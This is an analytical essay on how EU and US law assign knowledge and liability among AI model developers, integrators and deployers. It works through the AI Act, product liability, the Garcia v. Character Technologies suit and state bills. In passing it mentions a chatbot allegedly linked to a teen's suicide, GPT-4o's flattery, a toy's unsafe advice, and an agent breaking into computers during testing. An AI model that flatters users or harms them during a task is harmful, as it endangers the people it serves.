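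The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that developers must give integrators. It includes the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date, size, architecture and licence, the format and maximum length of its inputs and outputs, and the tools needed to connect it to other software. The developer must also describe what type of training data it used, where the data came from and how it selected them. The list does not include test results, error rates or known faults.

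Some of this information would help the loan company. The maximum input length would show whether the model can read a year of bank statements at once, and the usage policy would show whether the developer allows lending decisions. But the company could not tell from the number of parameters how often the model misreads a payslip, or from a statement that the training data came from public web pages and licensed books whether the data contained biased lending records. A developer could supply every item on the list, and the loan company could still be unable to estimate the risk to applicants.

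The company has a better argument under the general requirement. If a developer knows that its model confuses gross and net pay in tables, an integrator that hasn't heard about this hardly has a good understanding of the model's limitations. The developer might claim that its test results are trade secrets, but that is a weak reason to withhold a warning, because it can describe the fault without revealing how it found it.

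An integrator may also have to ask for the documents. Developers can show that they comply with the Act's rules on models by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to those rules. Signatories promise to send integrators the documents, with any necessary clarifications, within 14 days of a request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But an integrator that has never heard of a fault will not know to ask about it. Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) therefore recommends that suppliers also send notices unprompted, for example when an update could affect the risks of a customer's product.

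Schnurr lists what the maker of a high-risk product might need from its suppliers, including how performance varies between kinds of input, what can make it worse, how the supplier did its testing and which vulnerabilities it knows about. With these facts, the loan company could choose its tests much better than with Annex XII alone. It would still have to test the finished assistant, because the developer has never seen the bank's files.

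The documentation duties do not apply to open-source models unless they are among the most capable. An integrator can examine such a model's files, but those files do not record the faults its developer found in testing.

### A contract between strangers

From December 2027 the loan company will have a stronger claim to information. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of supplies, which removed any doubt that model developers are included.

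Such an agreement could cover what Annex XII omits, such as known errors in reading financial tables. But the two companies have to negotiate the details, and a small maker of loan software has little bargaining power against OpenAI or Google. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but companies won't have to use them.

The rule also depends on the companies knowing about each other. If the loan company uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, its contract may be with Amazon alone. Schnurr points out that a supplier may not know that its product has become part of a high-risk system, and that the system's provider may not know all its suppliers. He proposes passing information along the existing contracts, so the loan company would ask Amazon, and Amazon would ask Anthropic.

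He would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms. The exclusion would not protect a supplier with such a contract if its conduct or the circumstances showed that it knew about the use and had accepted it. These are one researcher's proposals, not the law. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project, but they are not responsible for its conclusions.

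Under Schnurr's limits, a developer would not have to answer questions about thousands of products it has never heard of. But like the draft rule on misuse trends, the limits could reward a developer for keeping no records. The exception for known uses would work better if it also covered uses the developer could have discovered with little effort, such as those a customer describes in every request.

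Article 25 exempts free, open-source components from the written agreement, but it does not exempt open-weights general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires a developer that publishes its model's files to have an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk product on them, even companies that downloaded the files without giving a name.

Whisper, by contrast, would probably fall outside both articles. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count as a general-purpose model, and OpenAI released Whisper under an open-source licence. A company that built a medical scribe on Whisper would then have no right under either article to learn what OpenAI knew about the model's tendency to invent text.

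### When the bank becomes the provider

A deployer can take on an integrator's duties without writing any software. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. If the bank sold the loan assistant to other banks under its own brand, it would become the provider. It would probably also become the provider if it bought a general office chatbot and told its officers to use it to assess applicants.

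The chatbot's original provider must then help the bank. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes" and targeted access for testing. This would be far more useful to the bank than the minimum list for models. The briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the changes to Article 25 first appeared during the final negotiations and were not in any institution's earlier position.

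The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is a narrower version of the loophole the Mozilla brief criticised in 2022, because the exclusion does not release a model developer from Article 53. But it can leave the bank without the most useful information.

If the bank simply buys the loan assistant, it remains a deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out its duties. The bank must assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the assistant, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the assistant presents a risk, it must stop using it and tell the loan company and the authorities. As a concession, banks satisfy the duty to monitor the assistant by following existing financial rules on internal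 governance, but those rules might not lead anyone to check whether a language model misreads payslips.

The Act requires both the developer and the bank to give the loan company information, but none of these articles requires the loan company to pass the bank's report on to the developer. The Act leaves that to contracts and goodwill. If the fault is in the model, the only company able to retrain it may never learn of the fault.

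There is a similar gap with logs. The loan company must keep the logs that are under its control, but as Schnurr notes, a company that uses a model through an API typically cannot see the supplier's logs.

### What developers of the strongest models must find out

The Act places further duties on developers of the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risk". This means harm that stems from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on a model. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

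The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) turns these general duties into specific tasks. Before release, a developer must write scenarios of how each systemic risk could cause harm. It must also consider, as far as it can reasonably foresee, the software that others may build the model into. The chapter suggests sources such as web searches, market analyses, interviews and databases of past incidents, none of which requires access to customers' requests.

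Every signatory must consider four risks: loss of human control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the examples given include discrimination. Bias in one bank's loan assistant would almost certainly not count as a systemic risk, but the same bias in products that hundreds of banks use might, if it stemmed from the model's advanced capabilities.

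To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know how widely lenders use its model. The Code lists the numbers of business users and end users as sources of risk, including people who use the model through other companies' products. A developer can easily count its own customers' accounts, but it would have to ask the loan company how many officers use the assistant.

The developer must also send the AI Office a report describing how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it. The report must explain the developer's assumptions and uncertainties about use and about the products that will contain the model. If these change materially, the developer must update the report. For its most capable models, the developer must generally provide an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one will replace it within a month.

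The Code is less exact about monitoring after release. It lists 11 example methods, including feedback forms, rewards for finding faults, searches of social media and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs. Developers must take the examples into account and do what is "appropriate". The Code sets no minimum share of traffic that developers must examine, so a company with many customers whose inputs and outputs it does not store could rely more on surveys and public complaints.

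A developer must monitor its model in its own products, but it has no equivalent duty for products that other companies build with the model. The monitoring duty therefore applies where the developer already sees the most of how its model is used, as Anthropic does with Claude Code.

### Incidents the developer hears about

Developers that sign the Code must look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell integrators and users how to report them. A developer would therefore find it hard to justify missing something as public as PIRG's report on the Kumma bear, even if its own monitoring had found nothing.

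The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. A developer has two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death, and 15 after serious harm to health or property or a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If an investigation took ten days, as Anthropic's did in the 2025 espionage case, the first report on a confirmed breach could be due midway through it under the five-day rule.

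The report must describe the victims, the chain of events and what the developer has done in response. The developer must later add an analysis of the cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output. It has to provide all of this only "to the best of their knowledge", and if it lacks a fact, it must record that. The developer must also describe how others have built the model into their products, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware".

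These phrases are sensible, because developers cannot report what they cannot find out. But they also limit the regulator to what the developer knows, which may be very little if the requests went through a hosting company or the developer deleted them. The Code justifies keeping track of relevant information beforehand on the grounds that evidence may be lost or overwritten before a developer learns of an incident. It does not specify how much of a customer's text the developer should store for that purpose.

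The Code also leaves a gap for open-weight models. It defines monitoring after release as lasting until the developer stops making the model available. The developer of a downloadable model could therefore take the files offline and stop monitoring, while every existing copy continued to work.

### One third of the original training

The loan company's own fine-tuning could in theory make it a model developer. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats fine-tuners as a separate group alongside developers, integrators and deployers. The Act has no separate role for them, so the Commission had to decide when changing a model amounts to making a new one. Its 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. A company whose fine-tuning exceeds that threshold takes on a model provider's duties, but only for its modification.

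Almost no integrator will reach the one-third threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and the loan company fine-tunes the whole model once on 50,000 old files of 4,000 tokens each, or 200 million tokens in total. Training takes roughly the same computation per token in both cases, so the company has used about one 75,000th of the original amount. To cross the threshold, it would need more than five trillion tokens, or about 1.25 billion loan files.

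A company that modifies a model may not know where the line is, because Annex XII does not require developers to tell integrators how much computation they used. If the company cannot find or estimate that figure, the guidelines set the line at a third of a fixed threshold, which is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the guidelines as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burdens. That is a good reason not to make the loan company write full model documentation after a weekend of fine-tuning. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of danger. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safety training takes little computation, so anyone who does this and republishes the model stays far below the compute threshold. They have no duties as a model provider, and they have duties as the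 provider of a high-risk system only if they build one.

Some responsibility then stays with the original developer. If it has signed the Code, it must make its safeguards robust enough against attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, given how it releases the model. Williams and colleagues propose testing whether a company knowingly and significantly weakened a model's safeguards, which would catch the most worrying modifications better than a measure of computation.

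The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU has final authority to interpret the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company well below the one-third threshold faces little regulatory risk for now.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

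The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. His firm represents model developers, and he found the Office very cooperative before August. He concludes that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

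The Commission can also run its own tests. Rules it adopted in July cover access to models through APIs, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). The AI Office can therefore compare a developer's test results with the model's behaviour, whereas an integrator can usually observe only the behaviour.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) gives integrators their own way to report a developer that they believe has broken Articles 53 to 55. The loan company could use it if a developer refused to supply the Annex XII documents or left out a serious limitation it knew about. The channel would not cover a complaint about the written agreement, because that duty is in Article 25.

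PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the channel for integrators is not anonymous, so a company using it would have to give its name. A small company may hesitate to accuse the supplier whose model runs its only product, although it has less to fear if it has already tested a competing model. The European Commission also has an anonymous whistleblower tool. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the tool as open to people who work with model providers, but it is unclear whether this includes a customer's employees.

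The channel is useful mainly because the AI Office can read documents that the integrator cannot. If the loan company reports that the model confuses gross and net pay, the Office can ask for the developer's test results and find out whether the developer already knew. If the developer had never noticed the fault, the Office would have a weaker case against it, since Article 53 mainly requires the developer to document the model, not to make it accurate.

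### Duties on the model before duties on its use

Most of the high-risk rules were also due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and toys. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the earlier date covers access to essential services, the category that includes lending.

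The Commission can therefore fine the developer for leaving the input length out of its documents 16 months before the AI Act requires the loan company to test whether its assistant assesses applicants accurately. Yet the loan company, as the integrator, is best placed to test the finished product. Laws on discrimination, data protection and consumer credit still apply to the bank in the meantime.

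Some products will have even longer, because a high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the deadline does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. This gives the loan company a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid redesigning the assistant. But developers retire their models, so the company may soon have to replace the one the assistant uses. If that counts as a significant change, the assistant would then have to meet the requirements.

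Since 2 December 2026, a new rule in the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It covers systems intended for this purpose and those that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lack adequate safeguards. A provider that controls its system through a website or platform may be expected to follow up reports of misuse. Open-source release also affects which corrections count as reasonable. The duty therefore depends on what a company can foresee and control, and applies even if the company has not discovered a particular offender. This works partly because anyone can recognise the forbidden output, whereas recognising an unfair loan suggestion requires comparing many applications.

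### Who compensates the victim

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but an injured person who wants compensation has to use other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will cover products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even if no one proves negligence. The manufacturer of a component, which can be software or a digital service, is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. A language model that supplies a toy's conversation would probably count as a component.

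If a child in Europe follows a talking toy bear's advice on lighting matches and is burned, the family could sue both the toymaker and the model's developer. To decide whether the product was defective, a court would consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. The developer could not defend itself just by proving that nobody on its staff had heard of the bear, but it could argue that its model was sound and that the toy's design was at fault, for example because the toymaker had left out a filter.

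A developer can also avoid liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although countries may limit this defence. The standard is objective, so the defence would not cover a fault that anyone could find by talking to the bear for an hour. A developer that keeps control of its model also remains responsible for defects that arise from its updates or from its failure to supply necessary safety updates.

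Courts can order companies to disclose evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. If a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. These rules would help the family if nobody can fully explain how the model works. They would help less if the developer never stored the conversation, because it would have no record to disclose.

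The directive does not cover open-source software that its author supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company like OpenAI published another speech model for free, a court might have to decide whether the release was a commercial activity. If it was not, a patient harmed by a sentence the model invented could still sue the company that built the model into its scribe.

The directive gives the rejected loan applicant almost no help, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination by itself. The applicant has to rely on national law and may have to prove which company was at fault, even though the evidence is spread between the bank, the loan company and the developer.

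In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later withdrew it.

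Axel Voss, who handled the proposal in the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal. In July 2025 a study for the Parliament by the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini called for strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single company liable to the victim. The applicant would not have to work out whether the bank, the loan company or the developer had made the mistake. To recover the money, the company that paid would have to work this out itself, and it would need the logs, test results and contracts.

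## American law: when a developer should have foreseen the use

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's AI Act. People injured by an AI product usually have to rely on tort law, the mostly state-level rules on when one party must compensate another for harm. Judges developed those rules for products such as cars, drugs and machine parts. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of whether they apply to a company that contributed to another company's chatbot. After her 14-year-old son died, Megan Garcia sued both Character Technologies, which made the chatbot app, and Google.

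### What Garcia alleged about Google

Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, in April 2023. According to his mother, he became addicted to it. He died by suicide in February 2024. The app's maker, Character Technologies, had trained the app's model itself, so the claims against it concerned a developer's own chatbot. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, which is also the developer's own chatbot. Such cases can help decide how safe a chatbot must be, but a developer can hardly claim not to know how people use its own app.

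The claims against Google bear more directly on the problem of distant uses. Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) alleges that Google's internal research had for years found the technology too dangerous to launch. The app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built chatbots at Google, which reportedly refused to release one because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. They left in 2021 to start Character Technologies. Google began selling the startup computing power in May 2023. In August 2024 it licensed the startup's model and rehired both founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

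The complaint goes further and calls Google a co-creator that contributed money, staff and technology. Garcia alleged this "upon information and belief", meaning that she believed it but did not yet have proof. Google told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

Some evidence emerged later, in court papers attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), her statement to a Senate committee. Shazeer swore that the startup's model drew on research he had published while at Google but contained none of Google's trade secrets, private code or private data. He also said Microsoft and Oracle had supplied most of the startup's computing until March 2023. The app launched in September 2022, so it had run for months without much help from Google's cloud. This weakens Garcia's claim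 that there would have been no product without Google's chips, though the startup may have needed them as it grew. Shazeer was a defendant, so he had an obvious interest in making these statements.

Garcia's lawyers answered with a statement from Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, who said she had given colleagues a "stark warning" in 2020 about releasing large language models to the public. If she is right, people at Google knew in general terms that such models could hurt users, but her statement does not show that anyone there knew how Character.AI talked to teenagers. Garcia alleged that Google could access the app's data, from which it could have learned this, but no court established whether Google had that access.

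### The ruling and the settlement

In an *Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress and let the other claims proceed. When deciding whether a claim can proceed at that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal claim.

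One theory against Google was that it had supplied a component of the app. The judge held that technology Google had made public did not count as a component it had supplied. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology and provided the computing the model needed. The judge found those allegations enough for the claim to continue.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting the startup, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. A bank that merely ignores red flags on a customer's account does not meet this standard. The judge thought Google's internal reports about LaMDA, the chatbot model the founders had worked on there, could support an inference that Google knew the startup was distributing a defective product. That was generous to Garcia because, according to Shazeer, the startup had built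 a new model.

On substantial help, the judge contrasted Google with Twitter, which the Supreme Court had refused to hold liable for a terrorist group's use of a service open to everyone. Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to one customer. By this reasoning, a developer that sells the same API to anyone with a credit card would be less exposed to liability than one that negotiates a custom arrangement, even though the second probably knows more about the use and can do more to make it safe.

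Her reasoning on negligence is less useful for developers. She wrote that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. But she considered the defendants together and did not explain how Google, which had not released the app, could have controlled the risk.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed "in principle" to settle this and other suits (Nolan 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The agreement included Google and both founders (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Few details of the settlement were released (Legal Newsline).

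So no jury decided what Google knew, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, which does not bind other courts. The judge treated the app as a product only where the harm came from its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not from the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to rule, at that stage, that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the First Amendment. The case offers little guidance on an ordinary API, because Google knew the founders, the startup and the app, whereas OpenAI may never have heard of the Kumma bear before consumer advocates tested it.

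### What a developer should have known

To win a negligence case, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. In Florida, a duty arises when a person's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" that the person can control. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, so a developer need not have known about a particular child or toy. Other states use different tests for duty.

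The toy bear is a fairly strong case for a duty. OpenAI knew that toymakers wanted its models and that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, and it could suspend a customer. OpenAI could also foresee that some companies would use Whisper in medicine despite the warning, but it lost most of its control over the model when it published the files. A court would probably focus on what OpenAI did before releasing Whisper and what it told people afterwards.

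A developer can easily foresee that banks will use its model, but the rejected loan applicant would still struggle to sue it for negligence, because negligence law usually does not compensate purely financial losses. The applicant would have to rely on laws against discrimination in lending, which apply mainly to the bank. Discrimination laws can sometimes reach software makers too. In 2024 a federal court in California let a job applicant sue Workday, which makes hiring software, as an agent of the employers that used it. The loan company resembles Workday much more than the model developer does.

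Garcia's lawyers argued that the defendants "knew, or in the exercise of reasonable care should have known" what the chatbot would do, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. "Should have known" describes constructive knowledge, so a court has to decide how thoroughly a reasonable company would have investigated.

Under a well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a developer could spend $20,000 a year searching system prompts to find children's toys that use its model, and testing the ones it found. Without this precaution, there is a 2% chance each year that a toy will cause $3 million of harm. If the precaution halved that chance, it would prevent an expected $30,000 of harm a year, and omitting it would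 be careless. If it reduced the chance by only a tenth, it would prevent an expected $6,000 of harm a year, and a court could reasonably excuse the developer for omitting it. Juries weigh much the same factors, though they rarely do the arithmetic.

A developer that deletes its customers' requests will know less, but it can still be liable under this standard. If a toymaker advertises that its bear runs on the developer's model, a court could find that the developer should have known about the bear even if nobody on its staff did. Deliberate ignorance can be worse than carelessness, because a court may treat it as actual knowledge. The Supreme Court did so in a 2011 patent case, where a company believed that a fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that stopped logging requests because it suspected what they contained would risk similar treatment.

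In practice, though, a developer can still benefit from looking less, because the injured person has to prove what a reasonable search would have found, which is harder without records. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, but routine deletion before then is generally lawful. Even when records exist, they may be hard to obtain. Garcia told the Senate that her lawyers had read her son's final messages but she had not been allowed to, because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets.

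### When a model counts as a component

American courts have long had to decide when a company that supplies a component is also liable for harm caused by the finished product. The Florida court applied the usual rule. A supplier is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating a sound component into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

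Whisper's invented sentences look like a defect in the component, because the model can write text during silence in any product that uses it. But Nabla retrained the model on its own data, so a patient would have to show that the original fault remained after the retraining. OpenAI could also argue that a free download is not a product, since many courts define a product as something distributed commercially.

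GPT-4o was less clearly defective itself, since many of the answers it gave in the toy bear would have been acceptable in a chatbot for adults. A family could point to the safeguards that weakened over a long conversation, which is a fault in the model. Otherwise the family would have to show that OpenAI substantially participated in designing the bear, and there is no public evidence that it did.

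The participation test may discourage developers from helping customers make safer products. If a developer's engineers spent a month with a toymaker, writing the system prompt and adjusting the filters, the toy would probably be safer, but the developer would be easier to sue. Courts have some room to avoid this result. The Florida judge cited a case in which the court held that designing car seats with the car's manufacturer did not by itself make a company a substantial participant. A sensible court would treat safety advice the same way.

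If the loan assistant tended to confuse gross and net pay, the fault would be in the model, but if its suggestion was unfair because the loan company had set the wrong minimum income, the fault would be in the integration. The component rule therefore requires someone to find out where the error began, and the loan company may be the only one with the records to show it. Even with that evidence, the applicant would probably not recover a purely financial loss, which product liability, like negligence, rarely covers.

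### Warning the expert in between

A drug company usually fulfils its duty to warn about a prescription drug by warning the doctor, who can weigh the risks for each patient. Courts have extended similar reasoning to industrial suppliers. California's Supreme Court set out a version in a 2016 asbestos case, *Webb v. Special Electric*. To meet its duty to end users this way, a supplier must either warn the buyer or know that the buyer is already aware of the specific danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn those users.

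This helps OpenAI most in the hospital case. Nabla already knew about Whisper's weaknesses, so another warning would have added little. Treating the doctor as a second safeguard would be less convincing. Drug warnings work because the doctor can act on them, but a doctor who knows that a scribe may invent sentences can reread the note and still cannot check it against a recording that Nabla has deleted.

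The rule is a poor fit for the toy. A five-year-old cannot use a warning, and FoloToy had not promised strong safeguards. A warning would help only if it led the company to change the toy, and after the consumer group's first test, OpenAI could not reasonably have relied on the company to do so without checking. The rule also applies to failures to warn and does not generally excuse a defective design.

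The loan company is a better intermediary because it tests software professionally. If the developer warned the company that the model misreads tables of gross and net pay, the company could test for the fault and have ordinary software do the calculation. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would not identify this danger. Developers therefore have a reason to publish detailed findings, because a precise warning protects them better.

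### Whether those who could foresee harm have reason to look

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the companies best able to predict harmful AI behaviour currently have the least incentive to do so. People instinctively predict what other people will do, but AI systems make mistakes that no person would. One image classifier seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow. Rane concludes that ordinary users should not have to foresee such failures, and developers should have to test their systems thoroughly and publish what they find.

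Google's experience in court supports her point about incentives. Garcia used warnings from Google's own researchers as evidence that the company had actual knowledge. Her lawyers would have had less evidence against a company that had never studied the risks. Rane also discusses *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a patient who told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman and later did. The court held that therapists can have a duty to protect someone their patient threatens. A developer that reads its customers' requests might worry that each threat it finds will create a similar duty to act.

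But "least incentive" is too strong. Rane also makes a more plausible claim, that developers have the time, incentive and resources to learn how their systems behave but lack a reason to investigate thoroughly and share the results. OpenAI disclosed the weakness in long conversations, and Anthropic publishes reports on the misuse of Claude. Developers also lose customers when their models fail, and negligence law already penalises a failure to make reasonable checks. The incentive to investigate and disclose is weakest for faults that would embarrass the developer, that customers cannot see and that hurt people who never chose the product.

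Rane also underestimates what others can foresee. The consumer group found the bear's fault by talking to it for up to an hour, while OpenAI missed the flattery in GPT-4o despite having complete access to the model. Her example of self-driving cars is less one-sided than she suggests. In 2025, a jury held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash in Florida involving its Autopilot system, but assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver. Rane writes that the jury was unconvinced by Tesla's argument that the driver should have prevented the crash.

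Rane's remedy also depends on information that developers often lack. She proposes legal presumptions about the dangers of AI behaviour, which a company could rebut with evidence such as independent tests on a representative sample of the model's actual uses. The developer of a downloadable model has no list of those uses to sample from. The loan company could provide such evidence for its own assistant much more easily, so Rane's proposal would work better if each company had to provide evidence for the part of the chain it can observe.

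### What legislatures have asked for

State and federal lawmakers have tried several ways to decide what developers must find out.

| Measure | Main requirement or offer | What the developer has to know about use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Little, because it could test for dangerous abilities |
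| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks, report on new models and report serious incidents | The uses it intends, and incidents it learns of |
| The proposed federal RISE Act | Disclose a product's design and known failures in return for protection from some lawsuits | That professionals use the product with clients |
| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | Protect people from foreseeable discrimination in decisions such as lending | Which decisions the system influences |
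| Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026 | Do not develop or deploy AI with certain harmful intentions | Only its own purpose |

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it partly because it did not account for whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and would have applied strict standards even to basic uses. His objection is sound for the loan assistant, because the risk to applicants depends on how the bank uses the model, and a smaller model could harm them just as much. But it is weak for the harms that SB 1047 mainly addressed. A model that can plan a large cyberattack is dangerous whether its developer sells it to banks or to games companies, and the developer can test for that ability without knowing who its customers are.

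A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It still covers models based on the computation used to train them, although Newsom had seemed to favour a use-based approach in his veto message. It requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have. They must disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, but the law does not include SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. It also does little for someone harmed by a toy or a medical note, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

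Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would adapt the rule about expert intermediaries to protect a developer from civil suits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer makes a mistake while using the developer's product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish the product's specifications and document its known limits and failures. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

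Hospitals would get the error rates that OpenAI left out of Whisper's documentation. But doctors would bear more of the liability for errors they cannot detect. It would be fairer to shield the developer from liability only for mistakes that the disclosed information would have helped the professional avoid. The bargain would not apply to the bear's maker, because it sells to families. It might not apply to the loan assistant either, because a loan officer works for the bank and the applicant is not the officer's client.

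Colorado's 2024 law divides duties between developers and deployers most explicitly. The developer of a high-risk system must use reasonable care to guard against discrimination it knows about or could reasonably foresee, and must give deployers the documents they need to assess the system. Deployers must assess the system and tell people when it helps make an important decision about them. In the loan case, the loan company is clearly the developer of the high-risk system, but it is less certain whether the company that trained the model also counts as one. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 and continued to debate revisions, so the original text is a better guide to how duties might be divided than to a company's current duties.

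Texas takes nearly the opposite approach. Its law prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, among other things. Under the law, unequal results alone do not prove discriminatory intent. A developer that never looks at its customers' products therefore faces little risk of liability.

### The liability debate of 2026

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing law would be more effective. Lawsuits let a court examine what happened, using each company's records. But they come after the injury, and a settlement like Garcia's can give the next developer almost no guidance. Ben Hayum of the Center for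 a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. A developer whose own agent breaks into someone's computers during a test can report quickly, because it chose the task, ran the model and has the logs. If the loan assistant leaked applicants' bank statements, the model's developer might hear about it from a newspaper. The task force's words, read literally, cover both incidents, but a duty to report immediately makes sense only once a company knows about the incident.

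Several senators from both parties propose going further, with civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models when someone misuses them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The effect on developers would depend heavily on what state of mind prosecutors had to prove. A crime that required actual knowledge would give developers another reason not to look for misuse, while one that included recklessness could also apply to developers who ignored obvious signs of an attack.

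Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, emphasizes the role of whoever gives the instructions. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) recounts his remarks at a Reuters event in September, where he compared AI agents to tools and resisted the idea that they "break loose" with wills of their own. He said that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews of the records showed the systems following someone's instructions. He also suggested that the agency's power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

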